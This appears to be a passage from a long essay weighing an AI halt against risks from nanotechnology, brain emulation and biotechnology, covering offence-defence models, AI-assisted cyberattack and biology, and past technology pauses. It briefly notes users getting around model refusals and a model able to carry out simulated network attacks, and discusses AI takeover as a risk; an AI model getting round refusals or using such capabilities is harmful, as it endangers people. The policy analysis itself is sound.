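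Yudkowsky (2008) also concluded that AI should come before nanotechnology. He based this on which technology would help people deal with the other, and considered it irrelevant which was more dangerous. He expected an aligned AI to help a good deal with nanotechnology, but could not see how nanotechnology would make such an AI easier to build. If people survived nanotechnology first, they would still have to face AI.

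Yudkowsky also thought nanotechnology would make the AI problem worse. Molecular nanotechnology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined. With enough computing power, a developer can find a working system by brute-force search without knowing why it works. This lowers the skill needed to build AI but doesn't help with alignment. He jokingly called the pattern "Moore's Law of Mad Science", after the long-running growth in computing power, and said that "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months.

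Cheap, powerful hardware would also make access to AI harder to restrict. The most advanced chips now depend on very few suppliers. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. The United States has pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China. Desktop nanocomputers would end this dependence on a few suppliers. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, adds that abundant hardware gives small projects a better chance of building AI, and small projects are less likely to be careful. So a halt that covered AI but let nanotechnology continue could eventually become unenforceable.

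Yudkowsky had earlier worried about nanocomputers for nearly the opposite reason. In the mailing-list post *No nanotech before AI*, he feared that governments would classify them as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers, specifically those at his own Singularity Institute. People's views on whether more hardware is dangerous depend partly on who they expect to use it.

The argument for building AI first holds only if the AI turns out well. In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped that a careful project might achieve this, and he thought that halting a technology tends to require impossible unanimity. He and Soares now believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current methods will kill everyone. If they are right, building it first would not protect people from nanotechnology. The argument also leaves out the safety research that McAleese counts in favour of delay.

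Nielsen objects to Bostrom's version for a different reason. If superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, he argues, speeding up nanotechnology only makes things worse. He also suspects that people's opinions about the right order depend on which danger they are discussing at the time. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about superintelligence, so work on superintelligence could seem like a safety measure. He doubts that many people would call it one now.

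### The case for brain emulation first

Some people want AI delayed so that emulations of human brains come first. Eth argues that a copied human mind would start with human values, whereas the builders of an AI designed from scratch would have to specify values such as fairness in a form the machine could use. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about how to detect antisocial tendencies in human minds. Brains also tolerate small errors. One emulation with ordinary human abilities would be unlikely to seize power, since billions of people already have those abilities and none of them has done so.

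Most of the danger would come afterwards, when somebody built a more powerful AI from scratch. Eth thinks emulations would handle this better than biological people. Societies could choose intelligent and ethical people to copy, and with enough hardware the copies might think a thousand times faster, which would give them more time to work on alignment. But he acknowledges that market competition might select for profitable workers instead of ethical ones, and that a more competitive economy could tighten the race to build AI.

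According to Eth, Bostrom replies that developing emulation first means going through two dangerous transitions, rather than the one that comes with developing AI first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI built from scratch carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and emulation a 5 per cent risk. Emulation first improves the odds only if the emulations can then bring the risk from AI below about 16 per cent, which seems fairly easy. Coupling can make this plan a poor one even if emulations are just as safe. Suppose half of all attempts at emulation produce neuromorphic AI instead, with a 30 per cent risk. When emulations do arrive, they then have to bring the later risk from AI below about 5 per cent for the plan to be worthwhile.

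Eth suggests promoting only the tools that favour emulation over neuromorphic AI. He proposes probes small enough to record activity inside living brain cells, because he thinks a faithful copy would need that detail and a loose imitation might not. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, powerful hardware makes emulation more likely, while better software favours AI designed from scratch. A halt enforced by restricting computer chips could therefore delay emulation too.

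Emulation seems unlikely to come before AI in any case. Yudkowsky pointed out that a society able to scan and run a whole brain would already have had more computing power, and probably much better brain science, than it needed to build AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to simulate the brain down to its molecules and that this is infeasible. A long AI halt would remove emulation's main competitor, but unless it also covered neuromorphic AI, it would leave open the route Bostrom fears most.

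### What halting AI would do to biology and nanotechnology

One objection to halting AI is that the risks from other technologies would remain. For this objection, AI's effect on other sciences matters more than their effect on AI. Eth describes AI research as an input to chip design, computer simulation of nanoscale materials, and neuroscience. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen expects superintelligence to hasten the discovery of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. If he is right, halting AI would also slow the emergence of these other risks.

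Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. The company says it had a candidate ready for safety studies in about 18 months. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial with 71 patients, in which those on the highest dose gained a little lung capacity over twelve weeks while those on a placebo lost some. The trial was too small to establish that the drug works. AI shortened the search for a molecule, but the drug still had to be tested in people, and the trial results were published more than three years after the first volunteers took it.

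In the other result, reported in September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Doctors might one day use such viruses to treat infections that resist antibiotics. The models' developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, presumably because they thought the method might otherwise work for those viruses too. Neither result measures how much faster biology as a whole is moving.

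More capable AI would probably speed up research further, but the rentosertib trial shows one reason the speedup may be smaller than the gain in intelligence. Nielsen points out that science depends on facts that somebody has to observe, sometimes over long periods. Robots could gather data faster, and he thinks superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks but that new ones would appear. Nanotechnology would face similar limits, since engineers usually need several generations of a design and have to run many experiments one after another.

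The stronger this coupling is, the less dangerous it is to wait. Suppose that a ten-year pause begins with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and, as before, that a successful superintelligence would have removed that hazard. If biology and nanotechnology barely advance without new AI, the hazard stays the same and the pause adds about 1 per cent to the total risk. If they advance anyway and the hazard climbs steadily to 0.5 per cent a year, the pause adds about 3 per cent. Strong coupling slows the growth of new dangers during a pause, but the world still spends ten more years exposed to the existing ones.

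Opponents of a pause use the same link between AI and other technologies to argue against pausing. They compare pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held up most other technologies. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth about tenfold, and in that case AI would soon be behind most innovation. Someone who wanted to stop only AI would then in practice be stopping nearly all new technology.

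Suppose a dangerous biological technique and a cure for one type of cancer each need twenty years of research at the present pace. If AI would double that pace, halting it delays both by ten years. If AI would make research ten times faster, both would arrive in two years without a halt, so halting it delays them by eighteen. The more AI would speed up research, the longer a halt delays both the danger and the cure.

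This makes it hard to press two common objections at full strength, that other dangers would continue unchecked during an AI pause and that the pause would stop progress everywhere. If AI drives most progress, a pause would slow the other dangers too, and if it doesn't, a pause would hold back much less progress. A critic can still hold both objections in a milder form by arguing that AI speeds up vaccines and other protection more than weapons, so a halt would mostly delay protection. The electricity comparison doesn't support that argument, which depends on the particular technologies involved.

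### What a cap on general-purpose AI would leave running

Most serious proposals target only the training of new and more capable general-purpose systems, so the electricity comparison is also wrong to treat AI as a single thing that is either on or off. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a ban under which people could keep today's chatbots and continue fitting them into their work. Self-driving cars could also continue, and there would be exemptions for medical AI, provided that it had adequate oversight and avoided "dangerous generality".

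How much progress would continue under a halt depends on how many uses of existing AI remain undeveloped. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing AI methods from building applications and adopting them, and predicts that the full economic effects will take decades. If that is right, a cap on new methods would still leave many years of work applying existing ones. People who expect rapid transformation think the cap would prevent far more progress, although even some of them believe that putting existing AI into robots would raise growth considerably. Others reply that robots also need training, often in simulations that use a lot of computing power, so limits on chips would slow robotics.

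There are technical reasons to think a halt could cover general-purpose AI but spare specialised systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) noted that many systems already outperformed people at particular tasks, and argued that advanced AI could develop as a collection of such services instead of one general agent. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins does not need to be able to negotiate or write software. If specialised models can do most of what biologists want, a halt to general-purpose AI would set medicine back relatively little.

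Narrow systems can also be dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* forecasts that if progress stays as uneven as it has been, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. The DNA models behind the 2025 virus designs are narrow scientific tools, so a cap on general-purpose training probably wouldn't cover them. Such a cap could prevent a superintelligence from taking control while still allowing much of AI-assisted biotechnology to continue.

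Exempting biology from the halt would therefore give up part of the safety described above. The more of AI's help to medical research the exemption preserves, the less the halt slows dangerous research that uses the same tools. An exemption could still separate some useful tools from harmful ones, for example by covering models that predict drug side effects and excluding those that design viruses able to infect people. Von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, overstated the difficulty when he wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". But regulators would have to redraw the line repeatedly as the tools changed, and they would have to judge what a model could do as well as how large it is.

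Generality is also a matter of degree. A medical AI assistant must understand ordinary language, read scans and research papers, and reason about unfamiliar cases, and a system that does all of this well may be able to do much else. Developers could make a permitted model more useful without increasing its size by giving it better software tools or connecting many copies.

Inspectors face a more practical difficulty, because the chips that run a hospital's diagnostic system could also help train a forbidden AI system. According to the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which uses of AI may continue will depend on what inspectors can verify, so better verification methods would allow more exemptions. With poor methods, a halt would have to shut down a lot of harmless AI to be sure of stopping dangerous AI.

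### Halting AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology together

The most direct answer to the objection that other technologies would remain dangerous is to halt them too. Joy proposed this in 2000, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben made a similar argument in *Enough* (2003), urging people to forgo human genetic enhancement, advanced nanotechnology and superhuman machines. McAleese also favours this in principle. A broader idea is to slow whole sectors, or even economic growth, until governments have built up surveillance and international cooperation.

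Halting other powerful technologies along with AI would reduce the danger from those technologies during the pause, so there would be less reason to hurry towards superintelligence for protection. It would also keep those technologies from speeding up AI, because nobody would be building the nanocomputers that could bring AI within reach of a small group, or the brain probes that could lead to neuromorphic AI.

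Nielsen's recipes for ruin are perhaps the best argument for a halt. Some might be so hard to defend against that no protective technology would help, even if it came first. His more plausible example is a self-copying machine that is easy to make and hard to stop. He thinks the only real protection against such a machine may be to keep people from developing it.

Enforcing a wider halt would be much harder, because biology has nothing like ASML. Researchers can do a great deal in ordinary laboratories with equipment that hospitals and universities also need. In the 2002 paper that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom considered it exceedingly difficult to prevent every breach of a ban when a technology needs no rare materials or large factories. He noted that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that one breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves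 in the wild. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because imperfect protection can still be useful, as house locks are even though they won't stop a determined burglar. That is a fair reply for most technologies, but it works less well for the ones that would kill everybody after a single failure, which are the main reason for wanting a wider halt.

Each additional halt also makes it less likely that all of them will hold. If three halts each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and they failed independently, all three would hold only about half the time. They might not fail independently, since a breakthrough in nanotechnology could cause the halt on AI to fail.

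A wider halt would also have more opponents. Patients and drug companies, who have no particular reason to resist a ban on superintelligence, would certainly resist one on biotechnology. Some supporters of technology already suspect that every restriction on AI feeds a general hostility to progress, and a halt covering three fields would seem to confirm this. Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite approach to Joy's. In the companion to their book, they recommend that a society worried about losing progress speed up other fields, by building more nuclear power stations and doing more experiments in biochemistry, though "not on deadly viruses".

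That exclusion suggests a more modest version, which would halt general-purpose AI and restrict a short list of especially dangerous projects in other fields, much as Kurzweil proposed for nanotechnology. It would leave most of medicine alone and could still reduce the risk of engineered pandemics. But much of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates comes from unforeseen causes, and the list could not include technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

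## What advanced technologies could do for defence

A ban on a short list of projects would leave people needing protection from whatever the list missed. One objection to a halt is that it would stop the technologies that could protect people best. Drexler made this argument about nanotechnology in 1986, and he expected AI to do much of the work on defences.

### Drexler's active shields

In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), Drexler considered how people could survive the arrival of assemblers, molecular machines able to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He expected a period of danger because a harmful self-copying machine, or replicator, would be much easier to design than a defence against it. Bacteria, similarly, are far simpler than the immune systems that fight them. Such defences would also need parts that only assemblers could make, so nobody could have them ready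 before it became possible to build dangerous replicators.

Drexler proposed several ways to get through this period. Whoever built assemblers first could hand out limited versions that made houses or computers but could not copy themselves indefinitely. Researchers who needed more freedom could use a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. If anyone broke in, a small charge would burn everything inside. Users could take out information but not machines, so they could safely test even a voracious replicator. The first builders might also destroy their records of how they built the assemblers. Drexler thought all these measures could only delay other groups. Stopping them for good would take policing "on a totalitarian scale", which he considered roughly as dangerous as the replicators.

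His lasting solution was the active shield, an automated defence that would fight hostile replicators somewhat as white blood cells fight bacteria. Engineers would develop shields by testing them against invented threats in sealed laboratories, and later in Earthlike environments in space. If AI engineers worked a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would give defenders the equivalent of a million years of human engineering.

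Drexler found immune systems encouraging because they have held off molecular attackers for a billion years. Defenders have home ground, stockpiles and local knowledge, and he saw no reason why assemblers should remove those advantages. But he acknowledged that immune systems often fail. A species survives those failures because some of its members live, while a shield for the whole biosphere might not get a second chance. The million-year lead also requires one group to stay ahead for a year with AI it can trust.

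Even then, Drexler thought the outcome of an open-ended arms race would be hard to predict. He expected the leading power to use its temporary military advantage to keep rivals from catching up, so the shield would have to stop only what attackers could build in secret. Much of the protection would therefore come from one power's dominance over the others.

### Why Drexler thought abstaining would fail

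Drexler argued that if individual researchers refused to do dangerous work, others would carry on, and that if a democracy banned the work, it would hand the lead to a more repressive state. He thought there was a reasonable case for giving up nuclear weapons, because a nuclear power can destroy a country but cannot use the bombs to govern it. But a state with replicators and advanced AI could occupy and rule a country whose people resisted, so he described abstaining alone as "unilateral disarmament in a situation where resistance cannot work". Fourteen years later, More used almost the same words against Joy.

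Drexler thought a worldwide ban was more promising but still almost impossible. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps, so negotiators would find no natural point at which to halt research. Inspectors would have to look for microscopic machines and intangible software, perhaps in a hacker's basement. Enforcing the ban by war would mean conquering nuclear-armed states. He did see a use for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" that held back particular threats until defences were ready.

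His point about verification is weaker for today's AI than for the AI he imagined, because training the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialised chips. His point about unilateral restraint, like More's, applies only if some major power stays out of the halt.

Other writers doubted that active shields would themselves be safe. A critic on Nanotechnology Now objected in 2004 that a defence fast enough to work would leave no time for a person to check its decisions, so machines would control weapons of mass destruction and could act on an error. Drexler had tried to separate shields from weapons, giving the example of a space defence that fired only at a massive flight of missiles, whichever side had launched them, and so could not help either side attack. That limits how the owner can use the shield, but it doesn't prevent a false alarm. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents,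 and Abuse* is also guarded about the military side. It gives "a clear yes" to whether well-meaning people can handle nanotechnology safely and "an apprehensive maybe" to whether they can keep the peace.

Nobody has built an assembler, so the idea is untested. People who now want superintelligence for protection have much the same plan, with an aligned AI in place of the shield. The problem with both plans is that the protection arrives only after somebody has built the dangerous technology.

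### Speeding up protection and slowing down threats

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the name "differential technological development" to the strategy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but the idea is much older. Sandberg mentions the Mohists of ancient China, who taught threatened cities to defend themselves in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

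Sandberg also co-wrote a fuller account, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, 2022). Its model is climate policy, in which governments promoted low-emission technologies that could replace more harmful ones. A technology can also reduce the danger from another without replacing it, as a vaccine does. The paper is written for the governments, philanthropists and companies that decide what research happens. In biology, they could fund vaccines and disease monitoring but not experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Regulators could delay the riskiest projects until those protections were in place.

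Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme in 2023 called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He wanted faster progress on clean indoor air, vaccines, early warning of epidemics, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He favoured defences that people can use without relying on a central authority, because an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them. He was much more cautious about superintelligence, and his programme is compatible with a pause on AI. In 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

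These strategies work best when the protective technology doesn't depend on the dangerous one. A city can install air filters before anyone engineers a plague, but an active shield is made by assemblers, so nobody can build one until assemblers exist. In that case, careful people can at most get the dangerous technology first and keep it contained while they build the defence. Superintelligence used as protection has the same problem, but most of the items on Buterin's list do not.

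Even plainly defensive work can help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI developed for defence may also speed up attacks and shift the balance between attack and defence in unpredictable ways. For example, a program that finds weaknesses in a hospital's computers is useful both to the hospital and to anyone who wants to extort money from it.

### What happens when both sides improve

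The offence-defence balance is roughly how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that writers measure it in several ways, including the cost to each side, the damage done and the incentive to strike. An older definition used a fixed ratio of costs, so if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the balance is 3 to 1.

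Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that this definition assumes the ratio stays the same when both sides spend more. They expected it to change, and used software flaws to show why. An attacker wants flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender independently finds D and repairs them all. The defender will have missed any given flaw with probability 1 − D/N, so the expected number left for the attacker is

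A × (1 − D/N).

If the program has ten flaws and both sides put in the same effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Expected flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. Early on, each side finds only a few flaws, usually different ones, so the attacker can use those the defender missed. Once both sides have found nearly all of the flaws, the attacker has almost none left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

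Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. A small army has to leave gaps in a long border, and the attacker can concentrate on one of them, but a large enough army can hold the entire border. In the Second World War, Germany went around the Maginot Line, the French fortifications along part of the eastern frontier. The line did not cover the Belgian border, and cost was a significant reason. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have been better placed if both countries had spent twice as much.

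The same reasoning applies to AI because better tools for finding software flaws have the same effect as both sides putting in more effort. Such tools might help attackers at first and defenders later. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender from the start. In the long run, defenders do well only if they can find most of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

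The order in which the two sides improve matters a great deal. If defenders get a tool that finds nine of the ten flaws while attackers can still find only one, the expected number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is 0.1. If attackers get the tool first, it is 8.1. This is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, regardless of whether the technology favours attack or defence once everyone has it.

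Some conflicts don't follow this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missile defence probably would not, although defence against drone swarms might. A society also probably could not prepare for every possible pathogen in the way a software company can, in principle, fix every flaw in a program, so defenders may gain little from a head start. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

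Some people find history reassuring because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offence and defence. For example, very few people have died from nuclear weapons since 1945, although no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

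### Cybersecurity

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, generally available. Instead, it gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. This was an example of differential technological development, though Anthropic had to build the dangerous capability first.

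The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests such models on simulated computer networks. In April, Mythos Preview completed an entire attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May the institute reported 6 of 10. With so few runs, chance could easily produce that difference. The simulated networks lacked the active defenders a well-run company would have. Still, an AI that can sometimes carry out a whole long attack could help criminals, so Anthropic had good reason to restrict the model.

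Defenders must repair flaws as well as find them. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. That share has probably risen since, because repairs had barely begun. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, however, defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. If they repair only half of the flaws they find, the attacker's expected total never falls as both sides find more. In the example above, it rises from about 1 when each side finds one flaw to 5 when each side finds all ten.

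When a software flaw is reported, somebody has to confirm that it is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. AI can help with the first two jobs, but it can do less for a hospital that runs an old scanner on software whose maker has gone out of business. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that lag behind in security, warns that defenders gain from better technology only if they invest in it. A small firm that does nothing while attackers adopt AI is worse off.

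Speed also matters. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an intruder who has to get past several defences before any of them raises an alarm. If the intruder becomes faster relative to the alarms, the defender can compensate by adding defences in proportion. But a small loss of relative speed for the defender raises the chance of a breach as much as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders have an advantage because they own the network and can slow it down. Without using AI, they can require a person to approve risky actions, limit how fast anyone can copy files, or lock an account after suspicious behaviour. Intruders often move slowly anyway, to avoid setting off alarms.

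Cybersecurity probably offers the best support for the claim that powerful AI protects people. A software repair is easy to copy, and once installed it stops anyone from exploiting the flaw. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that even publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers. An army gains much less from publishing a map of its minefields, but software flaws are hard to keep secret, Swire reasoned, and publicity prompts programmers to fix them.

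But this is a poor argument against halting AI now. Defenders would keep the models they already have, and they need to repair the backlog of known flaws more than they need better detection. A halt would also keep attackers' tools from improving while defenders fixed the flaws that present models can find. It would hurt defenders later if attackers obtained equally good models during the halt and only a stronger model could find the remaining flaws. Even then, if every developer observed the halt, attackers wouldn't have that stronger model either.

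### Biology

Joy feared that knowledge would be the only barrier left between a small group and a weapon. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested part of this fear by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks like those in ordinary virus research. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (four of 77) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (five of 76) in the other group.

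The result suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle, even for people with an AI tutor. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because with so few successes the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models dated from mid-2025, and today's are considerably better. The participants were also novices, so the trial did not test how much AI helps trained biologists.

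Better defences against pathogens mostly don't depend on superintelligence. Filters remove particles from indoor air, and ultraviolet lamps can kill airborne microbes. Some newer lamps use a wavelength that barely penetrates skin, though researchers are still studying how it affects indoor air chemistry. Unlike vaccines, these measures work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, cleaning the air is closer to guarding the whole border than to guessing where the attack will come. It doesn't stop diseases that spread through food or insects, and people could still infect each other in homes without the equipment.

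Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. This could reveal a disease that spreads for weeks before people feel ill. Existing computers can do most of the analysis, and existing AI may help pick out unusual sequences. The main requirements are regular sampling in enough places and officials who will act on a warning.

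Faster design would have done little to speed up Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed the vaccine within about two days. US regulators authorised it that December. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months. Trials, factories and distribution took the rest. More advanced AI might shorten some of those stages, for example by choosing candidates less likely to fail, but governments could also shorten them by preparing vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping factories ready.

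Biology still seems less favourable to defence than software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, and each of them has to accept it. An attacker could also target crops or wild ecosystems, which neither clean indoor air nor a human vaccine would protect.

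### Whether AI makes biological danger worse first

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay posted on an online forum, predicts that AI will make an engineered plague more likely for years before any AI is powerful enough to prevent one. The essay challenges the usual argument for developing advanced AI quickly, which is that an aligned superintelligence could prevent such a plague.

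AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The essay's author considers this unreliable, since users find ways around refusals and at least one competitor will probably have weaker ones, but treats both as minor problems. The main one is that AI speeds up biology in general. Nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, the author argues, but people will probably learn how within a hundred years even without AI. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, they will know how by 2036, even if no AI ever helps with a weapon. It seems impossible to advance biology without also advancing the dangerous parts.

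The world of 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than the world of 2126 without it, but people would have had only ten years, rather than a hundred, to notice the dangers and pass laws about them.

The author thinks a superintelligence could end the biological danger only by controlling all of science, which in practice means controlling the world. As long as people can use advanced biology freely, one of them could misuse it. The dangerous period would be short only if AI went quickly from speeding up research to having that much control, and people would then have very little time to make sure it was aligned. The author therefore thinks the scenarios with the least biological danger are also the ones where an AI takeover is the greatest danger.

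This is a strong objection to rushing, but parts of it go too far. The offence-defence balance still affects the size of the risk, although the author calls it irrelevant because more knowledge will raise the ability to cause extinction from zero to something above zero. A pathogen that would kill everyone in today's buildings might not do so in a world with clean air, good monitoring and protective equipment. One commenter also doubts that the ability is zero now, guessing that some states have had a substantial ability of this kind for decades and no reason to use it. If so, AI matters mainly because it could give that ability to people who do want to use it.

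Another commenter offers Mythos as a counterexample, arguing that defenders with a little lead time can repair every flaw it can find. The record of repairs suggests that this is harder than the commenter claims even for software, and people cannot be made immune to a disease overnight.

A better reply is that AI need not speed up everything equally. One commenter notes that the essay assumes AI will accelerate biological research but not the institutions that manage it. Another suggests that developers could steer AI by collecting data and training models specifically to monitor pathogens, detect hazards and help governments foresee dangerous technologies. This commenter admits that the approach would not work for ever but thinks it could gain a lot of time. Such systems could be narrow enough for outsiders to check that they did only their intended job, which would also reduce the worry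 about surveillance.

It would be a mistake to read this reply as a defence of racing to superintelligence.

It supports building narrow protective systems, which a halt on general-purpose AI could leave running. The essay's point about control also applies most strongly to people who expect the most from superintelligence. Filters, vaccines and monitoring can reduce the danger without control over all of science, but they do not end it. An AI that ended the danger would need something like the dominance Drexler expected his leading power to have. Anyone who rejects that much control should expect AI to remove only part of the background hazard, and in the timing model, a smaller reduction in that hazard justifies less hurry.

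### Which defences need more advanced AI

The defences above differ in how much they would lose from a halt. The assignments in this table are judgements, and the last three are the least certain because nobody has built those systems.

| Defence | AI it needs | Main obstacle now |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and protective equipment | None | Cost and installation |
| Approval steps, transfer limits and account locks on networks | None | Inconvenience and neglect |
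| Sequencing sewage and travellers' samples | None, though present AI may help | Funding and coverage |
| Designing vaccines for known families of viruses | Present AI is enough | Trials, factories and public trust |
| Finding and repairing common software flaws | Present AI | People to check and install repairs |
| Rapid cures for unfamiliar engineered diseases | Probably more advanced AI | Biological knowledge and testing |
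| Active shields against self-copying machines | Much more advanced AI, and assemblers | Neither exists |
| Ending nearly all existential risk from other technologies | Superintelligence with very wide control | Alignment, and whether people would accept it |

The defences in the first five rows offer most of the protection available in the next decade or so. A halt on new general-purpose models would leave that protection largely intact, provided the rules allowed people to keep using existing systems. These defences are limited more by money and political attention than by machine intelligence. A commenter on the biological essay argues that the United States is less ready for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, because public trust in health authorities has collapsed and their budgets have shrunk. A more capable model would not by itself restore that trust or funding.

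The lost-protection objection is much stronger for the last three rows. If self-copying machines or an unfamiliar plague appeared during a long halt, the world might badly need defences that only more advanced AI could design. This possibility matters more the longer the halt lasts, and it gives supporters of a halt a reason to build the simpler defences in the meantime.

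## What past halts of single technologies achieved

Governments and scientists have often stopped one technology while related ones continued. Some of these halts prevented much harm, others were only partly effective, and a few probably did more harm than good. None of the technologies closely resembles AI, but their history is better evidence than a general belief that nobody can stop progress.

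### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that technological restraint is more common than people think. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a ten-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, meant to spread "death dust" over an enemy, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. In an online comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed to be investigated.

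Maas thinks such halts are easy to miss. People rarely remember a weapon that nobody built, and they tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

But Maas's list has its own bias, because he looked for cases of restraint and left out failed attempts to halt a technology. Sandberg gives many examples of such failures, including campaigns against margarine, file sharing and recreational drugs. Some of the abandoned technologies on Maas's list were also never very attractive. He acknowledges that cost, technical difficulty or political infighting explains many of his cases, and finds genuine concern about danger, treaties or reputation in only a few. The list refutes the claim that people always build what they can, but it doesn't show how often serious attempts at restraint succeed.

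To avoid counting technologies that were unattractive anyway, the research group AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group has investigated three, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them. One is geoengineering to limit global warming, which might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. The others are nuclear power, which public opposition held back in many countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but medical ethics boards rarely allow them.

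Even in these cases, the sums may overstate the temptation, because a country that cooled the planet, for example, could not charge other countries for the benefit. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create.

An unjustified halt can also last. AI Impacts estimates that limits on nuclear power have sometimes cost tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. Regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they have good reason to refuse. And since firms built few plants, they did not learn to build them cheaply, which made nuclear power easier to reject. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use American nuclear regulation as evidence that governments can impede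 a technology, though they think much of that regulation was a mistake.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might give a common gut bacterium the gene for a toxin. Researchers appear to have kept to the pause. It ended about seven months later, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the resulting voluntary guidelines still prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

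The rest of molecular biology continued throughout the pause, which did not delay recombinant DNA research for long. By 1978 researchers had bacteria making human insulin, which went on sale in 1982. Laboratories generally followed the later rules, but not always. In 1977, for instance, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the authorities had certified it. The feared accidents did not happen, and regulators gradually relaxed the rules.

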